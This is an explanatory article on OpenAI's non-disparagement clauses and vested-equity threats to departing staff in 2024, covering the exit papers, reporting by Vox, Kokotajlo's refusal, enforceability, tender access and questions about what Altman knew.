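# OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and the vested equity controversy of May 2024

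## What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract promising never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a share in the company's value that they had already earned and that was often worth millions of dollars. The practice became public on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Within a week, OpenAI withdrew the threat to equity, removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it.

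Press reports often call the whole contract an "NDA", but it contained both a non-disclosure agreement and a non-disparagement clause. A non-disclosure agreement, or confidentiality obligation, stops a person from revealing a company's private information, and many technology companies ask for one. A non-disparagement clause prohibits criticizing the company, even based on public information. The May 2024 controversy was mainly about the non-disparagement clause and OpenAI's use of equity to get departing staff to agree to it.

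### April and May 2024

- April: Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle advanced AI, left the company and refused to sign. Fortune (2024) listed Kokotajlo among several safety researchers who had gone that year.
- 14 May: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they led the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems more capable than people under control. Sutskever posted a friendly farewell. Leike's message was "I resigned."
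- 17 May: Leike gave reasons at last, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Business Insider reported. Piper's first article appeared the same day.
- 18 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the equity provision and apologised for it.
- 22 May: Altman and other executives took questions from staff at a weekly meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Piper's second article came out that day with company documents attached.
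- 23 May: OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

The two resignations drew attention to how few former employees would talk about why they had left. Senior safety staff had been leaving for months, and outsiders were guessing at the reasons. Piper offered the exit contract as the explanation for this silence. That is a good explanation for former staff in general, but it fits Leike less well, since Leike spoke out sharply three days after resigning, and the article did not report whether Leike or Sutskever had signed anything.

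### Why the equity gave OpenAI so much leverage

OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs) rather than ordinary shares. The exit papers call them "Units". A PPU is a claim on future profits. Raines explained in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that holders end up with nothing if the company never turns a profit and they never find a buyer. OpenAI was far from profitable in 2024, and Raines cited a report that it could lose as much as $5 billion that year.

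Staff earned the units gradually, a process known as vesting. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of a company through which staff held their equity, set the default schedule. Nothing vested until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant did. The rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. OpenAI dropped the one-year wait in December 2025, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). People who left early lost their unvested units, as is normal. Employees assumed they owned their vested units, just as they owned the salary they had already been paid.

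Staff could not freely sell their vested units. OpenAI was private, so the units did not trade on a stock market, and under the Aestas agreement nobody could transfer them without the company's consent. A notice on OpenAI's website describes any transfer without written consent as void. In practice, staff could get cash only through a tender offer, an occasional sale arranged by the company in which investors buy units from current and former staff.

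CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that OpenAI had held three such rounds by June 2024, the first in mid-2021 and the latest ending in March 2024. Former employees usually sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Bloomberg reported that a February 2024 deal letting staff sell their stakes valued the company at $86 billion. A person who missed a round might wait a year or more for the next one and had no other buyer.

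### The exit papers, clause by clause

A set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024) consisted of a letter confirming the resignation and a contract titled "General Release". The letter gave anyone with vested equity 60 days to sign away their legal claims "in order to retain such Units", but the contract lapsed unless the employee signed it within seven days.

In much of the General Release, the employee gives up legal claims against OpenAI arising from anything that happened up to the date of the agreement, including claims the employee doesn't know about. The listed claims include discrimination, unpaid compensation, defamation and whistleblowing. Departing staff at many companies sign waivers like this, but some terms later in the document are unusual.

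The non-disparagement clause in paragraph 14 bars the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, directors, employees, investors and affiliates. Piper described the clause as lasting for life because it has no end date. It also makes no exception for true statements, which can be disparaging even though they aren't defamatory or libelous.

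The clause covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It is hard to tell how much criticism that allows. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a former employee who had signed recalled assuming that the clause could not apply to reasonable, factual criticism. A cautious person with a lot of money at stake might not have relied on that assumption.

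Under paragraph 10, the employee must keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". The employee may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but is liable if any of them repeats them. Strictly, the paragraph covers the "terms and monetary settlement amount" and not the agreement's existence, though Piper wrote that merely acknowledging the agreement broke it. The difference is slight in practice, because an employee who says "I can't criticise OpenAI, I signed something" has disclosed a term. Even after OpenAI had lifted the non-disparagement clause, one former employee said they were unsure whether they could mention that it had existed, and wrote to the company for permission.

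Paragraph 12 adds an ordinary confidentiality obligation covering information such as trade secrets, strategies and forecasts. Staff had already accepted a similar obligation when they joined, so anyone who declined to sign still could not publish OpenAI's secrets. The General Release left that earlier obligation in force.

Paragraph 11 sets out the penalties. An employee who breaks the promises on secrecy or disparagement is liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If OpenAI establishes a breach, it can also take back anything it gave under the agreement, including equity, and recover its legal fees. Disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco instead of a judge or jury. The same paragraph mentions "non-competition" obligations "set forth in this Agreement", apparently left over from a template, since this version contains no ban on competing.

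Paragraph 14 also contains a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, suppliers and investors, among others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* took this to forbid any action that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton replied that it was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, and a note added to the post conceded that he might be right. The wording fits Hilton's reading better, since it covers particular relationships rather than the company's value. Still, a former employee who advised a job candidate against joining OpenAI might well have worried about breaching it.

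The papers allowed the employee to file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, but not to collect money from OpenAI for doing so. The employee could also exercise rights under American labour law that no contract can remove, and could disclose information about sexual harassment. The agreement still barred the employee from criticising OpenAI to the press, the public or colleagues at other companies.

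### What the holding company could do

The exit papers relied on the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023. Staff held their units through a linked management company, and the rules on vesting and cancellation still applied to them. The agreement gave OpenAI four powers over former staff.

1. If a leaver did not sign a general release within 60 days, the leaver's units fell to zero, vested ones included, and the leaver had to repay any distributions received in the meantime.
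2. OpenAI could cancel the units of a person whom it removed on certain grounds, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company".
3. It could buy out a former employee at any time, for cash equal to "Fair Market Value".
4. It could decide when a tender offer took place, at what price, and which unit holders could take part.

OpenAI could use the power to cancel only after removing someone as a member on one of three grounds from a longer list. The end of a person's employment is a separate ground that does not carry this power, so the text is narrower than Piper's second article, which described the power as reaching any employee whom the company dismissed. Two of the three grounds are technical and concern improper transfers and units with too many underlying owners. The third is broad. It covers "Cause", the usual term for serious misconduct, and any case in which OpenAI determined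 in good faith that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. This ground could have applied to a dismissed employee whom the company regarded as a danger to it.

Former employees also worried that OpenAI could use its buyout power to take back their units for nothing. They told CNBC that with each grant, they had sent the tax authorities a form giving the units' fair market value as $0. They asked OpenAI whether it could buy them out at that price, and it answered that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

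Control over tenders was probably the most useful of the four powers, because OpenAI could exclude someone from a tender without cancelling anything, making an accusation or going to arbitration.

### How a "general release" came to include a speech ban

When new employees accepted their units, they agreed to sign a general release on leaving, and few gave the line much thought. They did not agree to a non-disparagement clause. In ordinary legal usage a general release is a waiver of claims, and the 2023 OpenAI agreement describes it that way, as covering "all matters relating to the Company" up to the person's departure. Such a release deals with past grievances, while a promise never to criticise the company restricts what a person can say for the rest of their life.

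A short phrase in the same section linked the two by requiring the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI wrote the release, and employees first saw it when they were leaving, at which point refusing to sign could already cost them vested equity. The section protected a few of their rights, such as rights to payments already due, but did not mention speech.

"General release" seems more naturally to mean only the usual waiver, in which case an employee who signed a plain waiver had met the condition and could keep their vested units without promising silence. If OpenAI could instead put any terms it liked into the release, nobody's units were really vested, because the company could always demand something unacceptable and cancel them when the person refused. But a departing employee who relied on the narrower meaning would have had to defend that reading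 against OpenAI's lawyers with the equity at risk.

Under general principles of contract law, a promise is binding only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Employers commonly offer severance in exchange for a departing employee's silence. The only consideration the OpenAI release lists is that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", meaning equity the employee had already earned.

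OpenAI could have argued that the units had always depended on signing a release, so letting someone keep them was a real benefit. That argument works reasonably well for the waiver of claims, which employees had accepted in advance, but much less well for the promises about speech and secrecy, because employees had not agreed to those beforehand.

### An illustration with $2 million

In this example with invented figures, an employee receives units worth $3 million and leaves after two years and eight months. Under the terms in the documents, a quarter of the units ($750,000) vested at the first anniversary, followed by 20 of the 36 monthly instalments ($1.25 million). If the price stays the same, the employee has $2 million in vested units, and the remaining $1 million lapses.

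| What happens | Units on paper | Cash the person can raise | Free to criticise OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person signs | $2 million | Up to $2 million, at the next tender open to them | No, for life |
| The person refuses | $0 after 60 days | $0 | Yes |
| The person signs and later criticises | $0 if OpenAI proves a breach | $0, and the person owes damages and legal fees | No |
| The person refuses, and OpenAI leaves the units in place but bars any sale | $2 million | $0 for as long as the bar lasts | Yes |

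Signing and then speaking has the worst financial outcome. If an arbitrator put the harm to OpenAI at $500,000, the employee would be $2.5 million worse off before legal fees, and a higher figure could exceed everything the person owned. In the last row, the person keeps the units and OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing, but the person cannot get money for them until OpenAI relents, distributes profits or goes public.

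All four rows describe what the papers allowed. OpenAI has stated that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

### What Piper's two articles established

The article of 17 May drew on an exit agreement that Piper had seen, Kokotajlo's public statements and sources close to the company. It established that the exit agreement was secret, that its non-disparagement clause had no end date, and that staff could lose vested equity if they refused to sign or broke the agreement. The article did not reproduce the documents, so readers could not yet check the wording.

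Piper's second article, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, appeared in Vox on 22 May 2024. It drew on hundreds of pages of leaked material, including termination letters, emails between OpenAI and departing staff, and the holding company agreement. Vox published the key passages and, a day later, added three versions of the exit papers. Readers could now check the 60-day condition and see that senior executives had signed the documents.

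The second article also reported that when one former employee declined the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent another set. It replaced the threat of losing the units with a warning that anyone who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI's statement to Vox after the first article, that it would not cancel vested equity, did not address this threat. CNBC later saw the same wording, along with a condition that sellers comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI", so even a person who had signed depended on the company's judgement at every sale.

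### Agreements from before 2019

Not all of the non-disparagement agreements threatened the signer's equity. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and at first had no equity to give. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the agreements to at least 2017, and its opening paragraphs describe all of them as threatening equity. A former employee from 2017 corrected this in the comments, writing that their agreement had a non-disparagement clause but didn't mention equity, because they had none. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the equity provision had been in place since 2019.

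The post's estimate that more than 500 people may have signed therefore covers two groups. Those who left in the nonprofit years made a lifelong promise that they could have refused without losing any equity. Those who held units after 2019 would have put their vested pay at risk by refusing.

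## The critics' case: earned pay was used to prevent criticism

Former employees and their supporters built much of their case on OpenAI's own statements. The company had warned that AI systems smarter than people could be very dangerous, and its co-founder Greg Brockman told Piper in 2019 that it wanted "broad input" on how to govern them. In 2024 no government had much power to check OpenAI's work, so the public depended heavily on what the people who worked there were willing to say. The critics argued that OpenAI had made those people choose between their vested equity and their right to speak. Kokotajlo wrote that June that silencing researchers was dangerous while they were "some of the only people in a position to warn the public".

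The secrecy of the agreements added to the harm, because outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised this concern about former staff whose new jobs involved judging AI companies, and its list included senior figures at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. The post could not establish which of them had signed, and three people on the list replied that they never had. It proposed that former staff who were free to criticise OpenAI say so publicly, which would make the others' silence a stronger sign that they were not free to do so. The "canaries" in the title refer to a similar practice, in which a company posts a notice that it has received no secret government order for customer data and removes the notice if one arrives.

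Some critics also suspected that the agreements had helped Altman return as CEO after OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, when former staff mostly stayed quiet. This is hard to test, since the board gave few specifics about why it fired him.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME. He hoped the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. By his account, he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and Altman seemed to agree, but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans.

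OpenAI then gave him the exit papers. He later said the documents and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. After much thought, he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak in future mattered more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted this, he wrote, "and we parted ways".

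Kokotajlo estimated at the time that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up. TIME later put the equity at about $2 million. By those figures, the family's other assets would have been worth roughly $350,000, though Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the units.

In the same online discussion, he wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, but wasn't sure what he would want to say and didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Some readers wondered whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. One reader replied that a promise never to criticise a leading AI company should disqualify a person from leading work on AI safety or policy, so for someone likely to do that work, refusing to sign was worth losing the money.

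After refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligation he had accepted when he was hired. He could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI, but he could not use the company's private information to show why.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, although early coverage reported that he had surrendered it and he evidently believed he had. He left in April, so the 60 days could not have run out before the end of May, and OpenAI withdrew the threat to cancel the equity on 23 May. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented him without charge, wrote of OpenAI restoring the equity, but the deadline for cancelling it had not passed. Kokotajlo was therefore prepared to lose the $2 million but did not lose it. To turn the units into cash, he still needed OpenAI to let him join a tender offer.

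### Seven days to sign

Most people who received the papers signed them. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year before the story broke, wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity.

In emails that Vox obtained, employees asked OpenAI for more than the seven days allowed to review the papers. One wanted another week, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks. OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

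The emails were hard to reconcile with the 60 days that OpenAI's own letter allowed. Someone who let the first week pass still had more than seven weeks to save their units, but no valid document to sign unless OpenAI issued another. A week is also very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a long contract with millions of dollars at stake.

Piper asked four specialists in employment and labour law whether this was "by the book". She quoted one of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

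After one former employee got legal advice, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from tender offers. He said the company had a "legal retaliation toolbox". Piper thought it was revealing that OpenAI had switched to this threat without defending the legality of its first one, which was to cancel vested equity. The switch suggests that OpenAI's lawyers had doubts about cancellation, but they may simply have preferred a power that was easier to use.

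### Whether the agreements were enforceable

In a forum post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer argued that the agreement was unenforceable, partly because letting people keep their own units gave them nothing new in return for silence. American employers can usually impose new terms on current staff because most employees have no right to keep their jobs, so continued employment counts as something received in return. Keeping vested units does not count in the same way, because employees already have a right to them.

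The post also questioned whether there had been a "meeting of the minds", the shared understanding of terms that a contract requires, since staff who agreed to a general release had no reason to expect it to contain a non-disparagement clause.

The lawyer was not licensed in California or Delaware, the states whose law probably applied, and had not seen the contracts. In the post, the lawyer therefore named two things that might make the agreement enforceable. Readers can check both against the documents Vox published.

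- The original contract might have defined "general release" in an unusual way. The Aestas agreement did not, though OpenAI could still have relied on its power to decide what form of release was acceptable.
- OpenAI might have added a sweetener, such as its own promise not to criticise the employee. Even a small one could be enough, because contract law does not require the two sides to exchange things of equal value. The standard papers contain none. A few senior people did have mutual non-disparagement agreements, which would be harder to attack on this ground.

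Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company fired him just before his first equity units were due to vest, then offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused. This offer would have been easier to defend, since OpenAI was offering him equity he had not yet earned in return for his silence.

Beth Barnes, who had signed the release, later took legal advice and came to believe that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court publicly ruled on the question. Based on the documents, the case against the speech ban looks strong, but departing employees had only about a week to work that out.

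### What labour law added

Some departing employees had a separate argument under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over wages, hours and working conditions. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the act, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks the law merely by offering an employee severance pay in exchange for accepting broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Under that rule, even a person who refused to sign could complain about the offer.

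Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) describes two clauses in the McLaren Macomb case that closely resemble OpenAI's. One prohibited statements that could "disparage or harm the image of the Employer". The other let the employee reveal the terms only to a spouse or a professional adviser. In March 2023, guidance from the NLRB's general counsel suggested that employers could still forbid "maliciously untrue" statements. OpenAI's clause was much broader because it made no exception for true statements.

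The ruling would still have been of limited use to OpenAI's safety researchers. Axios' *Labor Board says non-disparagement clauses are unlawful* (2023) noted that it does not protect supervisors, and McDermott Will & Emery's *NLRB Attacks Confidentiality Clauses in Employee Releases* explains that Supreme Court decisions exclude managers too. People who led research teams may well have fallen outside it. OpenAI could also have pointed to the line in its papers preserving rights under labour law. More importantly, the act protects speech about pay and working conditions, which may not cover a former employee's claim that OpenAI is handling a dangerous technology badly.

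The ruling's future is also in doubt. The general counsel's office withdrew the guidance in February 2025, but the board still applied the ruling in April 2026, as did an administrative law judge the following month, according to Venable. In the April decision, two board members said they were open to reconsidering the ruling but lacked the three votes needed to overturn it. A third Republican member has since joined the board. The law firm Benesch reported that the board's general counsel asked it to overrule the ruling on 26 August 2026.

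### How much of this was ordinary practice

In May 2024, before reading Piper's reporting, one lawyer who drafts this type of employment agreement said OpenAI had mostly followed standard practice. The lawyer thought anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and would be surprised if OpenAI's rival Anthropic did not use them too. The lawyer also thought people who sign without legal advice have only themselves to blame.

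Even so, the lawyer would not defend OpenAI's use of a "release of claims" to obtain lifelong silence and secrecy, or the seven-day deadline, which was highly unusual; 21 days would have been more normal. These exceptions cover much of what the critics complained about. It is also hard to fault people for not consulting a lawyer when OpenAI had refused them the time to do so.

Hilton considered the agreements highly inappropriate, but thought that *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* exaggerated their reach. He believed the non-interference clause only stopped people from stealing business relationships, so a government official could do work that cost OpenAI money without breaching it. One of the post's defenders replied that "interference" in contracts usually covers anything that disrupts or damages a business. Hilton added that people in policy and testing jobs rarely criticise individual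 companies because they don't want to seem partisan, and that several of these jobs require them to give up their equity. He disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

Hilton did not want to accuse any individual of a serious breach of trust without clear evidence that the agreement had influenced what they said or did. His critics asked how anyone could get such evidence when the clause worked by keeping people silent. Both points seem right. It would be unfair to assume that a particular official had held back, but the public had no way to find out whether one had. Officials can normally declare a conflict of interest, but OpenAI's agreement required signers to keep its terms secret.

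### What actually restrained people

Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Her account fits the critics' case less well than Hilton's does. She wrote that she was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have sold earlier, but chances to sell were rare, and OpenAI did not let her donate it. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. Signing probably had some effect on her, mainly because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information.

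She thought that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle, but that other causes mattered more than the non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality obligations already barred criticism based on anything a person had seen inside the company, so the clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. Companies could also punish critics informally, such as by cooperating less on research or making life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. And many researchers preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

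Kokotajlo's experience supports her point about confidentiality. He had never accepted the non-disparagement clause, yet when he helped organise an open letter in June 2024, his public allegations contained little detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that agreements staff had signed as a condition of working at OpenAI might explain the lack of detail.

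Barnes was describing her own case, though, and she hadn't known about the threat to her equity, whereas Hilton knew about it and signed because of it. Confidentiality obligations also still allow an informed person to share their overall judgement, which is valuable. When Kokotajlo announced that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, he revealed no secrets, but outsiders learned that someone who had seen its work up close no longer trusted it. A former employee who had signed the release would have had good reason to fear losing their equity for saying the same.

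## OpenAI's case: the clause was never used and has been withdrawn

OpenAI's leaders publicly apologised for the equity threat and argued that it had done less harm than the documents suggested. They said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, that Altman had not known about the provision, and that former staff were now free to speak.

Altman made the first two claims on 18 May 2024, in a post that Vox quoted. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI would not take it from people who refused to sign. He said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Critics complained that the post did too little for people who had already signed. Four days later the company told Vox that it was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements and was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Piper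 called this a huge step forward from Altman's post, though she thought OpenAI still had a lot to fix.

### Whether anyone lost vested equity

Nobody has documented a case in which OpenAI cancelled a former employee's vested units. The company has repeatedly denied doing so and told Vox that it never had, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents".

The absence of a known case is fairly good evidence that OpenAI never used the clause. The people most exposed to the 60-day rule had refused to sign, and they had not promised to keep the exit papers secret. Anyone who had lost millions of dollars this way could have said so, and after May 2024 journalists would have been eager to listen.

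Perhaps very few people refused to sign, though. Besides Kokotajlo, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed three former employees who were not bound, either because they had refused or because OpenAI had never offered them the agreement. If nearly everyone signed, OpenAI seldom had the chance to carry out its threat, and its clean record is weak evidence of what it would have done.

The denial is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning to a departing employee that not signing could affect their equity, which a representative said was "true for everyone". If OpenAI had always let people who refused keep their units, then staff were promising lifelong silence to avoid a loss the company never imposed. That is better than cancelling the units, but it does little for the people who believed the warning and signed.

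A list of everyone who had left with vested units since 2019, showing who signed and what each person held after 60 days, would settle whether OpenAI ever used the clause. OpenAI must have most of this information, and an outside auditor could check it without publishing anyone's name.

### Access to share sales since 2024

Altman's promise did not cover share sales. When Piper asked whether OpenAI had excluded former employees from these sales or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". The spokesperson did not mention people who had refused to sign.

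OpenAI gave CNBC a stronger answer in June 2024, saying it had offered all "eligible" current and former employees a chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. But some exit papers had made anyone who refused to sign ineligible, so the offer could have excluded the people in question. Former employees had also faced lower sale limits and longer waits, so the same price didn't guarantee them an equal chance to sell.

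OpenAI had ordinary business reasons for some of this. It explained in an internal document obtained by CNBC that opening sales to former staff later avoided delays for current staff. Former staff who had joined competitors sold privately, outside the tender, because OpenAI had to give every participant in a tender the same information, which had included unannounced dealings with Microsoft. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone, since private companies usually keep a lot of discretion over resales. Two other lawyers thought the treatment of people at competitors might be open to legal challenge.

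Later that month OpenAI changed the rules, as CNBC reported in *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), citing a document shared with unit holders.

| | Earlier rounds | The policy of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit for former staff | $2 million in at least two rounds, against $10 million for current staff | The same as for current staff |
| Former staff at competitors | Private deals outside the tender | Included with other former staff |
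| Priority | Former staff usually sold months later | Current staff go first if there are too many sellers |
| Forced buyout at "fair market value" | Allowed at any time | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise its documents |

The priority rule can still limit how much former staff sell. Suppose investors agree to buy $100 million of units, current staff want to sell $80 million and former staff want to sell $40 million. Current staff sell everything, and former staff share the remaining $20 million, half of what they wanted. But the rule applies equally to the company's critics and admirers, so it is poorly suited to punishing particular people.

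More importantly, CNBC quoted no promise about people who had refused to sign or who criticised OpenAI. Piper had asked for that commitment in May. The June document was also a company policy, which OpenAI could presumably change again, whereas the power to choose who took part in a tender was written into the holding company agreement.

Former staff have since had several chances to sell their shares. Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that about 400 current and former employees could sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December, at $210 a share and up to $10 million each, if they had held their equity for two years. The new rules potentially allowed even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and founded its rival Anthropic, to sell. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described plans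 for a much larger sale, again open to former staff, at a company valuation of $500 billion. By June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight sales in five years and was planning another, according to figures from The Information cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). CNBC had counted three by June 2024, so most came after the controversy.

OpenAI also relaxed its rules on donating equity. The company had been able to exclude former staff from the rounds in which employees could donate units to charity, and the June 2024 policy did not change this. Field later reported in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that the company had opened donations to current and former staff after years of complaints.

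Some former employees still cannot sell their shares. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, holding about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company's planned stock market listing. "So I'm just stuck", he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*. Ho does not link this to criticism or to exit papers, and a minimum holding period like the one in the SoftBank sale would explain it. The day after leaving, he publicly told former colleagues that the leading AI companies were overvalued, in a post that someone bound by the old clause might have hesitated to write.

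No former employee is publicly known to have lost access to a tender since June 2024 for refusing to sign or for speaking out. Comparing each tender's invitation list with the list of who had signed would show whether there are unreported cases. If OpenAI lists on a stock market, its control over tenders will matter much less, because former staff will be able to sell to anyone once the initial waiting period ends.

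### What Altman knew

Altman's post referred to a provision in "our previous exit docs", which other executives signed. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the exit agreement containing the non-disparagement clause. But Altman signed the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, which gave OpenAI the power to cancel the units. Piper found three signatures on its signature page, all of them Altman's.

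Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clause. His signatures don't quite show that, because he could have signed without noticing it. Courts generally hold people to what they sign whether or not they have read it, so Altman was responsible for the terms. But chief executives sign many long agreements drafted by lawyers, often after reading only a summary. The three signatures suggest that he was signing for several related entities at once, which looks like routine corporate paperwork.

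The provision dated from 2019, so Altman had about five years to hear of it. But because the language already existed, lawyers working on the 2023 agreement may have carried it over without drawing his attention to it. The clause was unusual and affected the pay of everyone at the company, so a careful lawyer would probably have mentioned it. There is no public record of what Altman's lawyers told him.

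It is also unclear how much Altman was denying. He may have meant only that he did not know staff were using the threat to obtain promises of silence. His signature on the Aestas agreement doesn't contradict that, because the agreement required a "general release" and did not mention criticism. But his post described a provision about "potential equity cancellation" that should never have been "in any documents or communication". Most readers would take this as a denial that he knew the provision existed, which is much harder to reconcile with the agreement he signed.

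Critics also argued that Altman could hardly have believed that nearly everyone who left OpenAI had promised, in return for nothing, never to criticise it. This is a good point if he knew they were making that promise, but the documents do not establish that he did. Some of his defenders argued that a shrewd executive would never have approved such embarrassing terms, since they were bound to become public. That argument seems weak, because the terms had stayed out of the press for about five years and might have stayed out longer without Kokotajlo's refusal.

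Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" but did not directly answer the question.

Kwon's position was more difficult because he had signed a letter containing the threat. He wrote to staff that the team "did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for the delay. He did not claim to have been unaware of the threat. He sent the message in the days after Piper's first article, so OpenAI would have noticed the problem in the second half of April. Critics at the time cited a different timeline from the company, in which it noticed in February and began updating the papers in April.

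The difference matters because Lightcap signed a set of the old papers as late as 29 April. If Kwon's date is right, OpenAI had known about the problem for perhaps a week or two, and slow administration could explain why the old papers were still in use. If OpenAI had known since February, it kept threatening departing staff for more than two months after recognising that the threat was a mistake. Both dates may be right, if one person spotted the problem in February and the legal team took it up in April. Neither date shows when anyone informed Altman. The internal messages from those months would show that, as would any summary his lawyers gave him before he signed in 2023.

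### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the agreements, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegation.

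According to Futurism, the accusation rested on Altman telling an all-hands meeting that he knew nothing of the clause, and on Vox then publishing the documents with his signature. Markov's declaration is therefore useful evidence that Altman repeated the denial to his own staff, but Markov seems to have inferred that the denial was false from the same signature everyone else had seen.

Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is some reason for caution. But he also had a strong financial reason to stay quiet. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

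Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief. She was deciding whether parts of the lawsuit could go ahead, and she wrote in her order that the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions at that stage. She made no finding on whether Markov was right.

A year later the case went to trial in Oakland, California, and Altman's honesty became a major theme. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati and the former board member Helen Toner to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The exit papers would have suited that attack, but it is unclear whether anyone raised them. The Verge (2026) compiled a long list of the public exhibits, which could include a document showing who approved the equity clause.

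KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026. The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not have to decide whether Altman had told the truth about anything, so neither side can fairly cite the verdict as evidence about the exit papers.

### Who was released, and how firmly

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI sent a memo to former employees individually, assuring them that their vested units were safe "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

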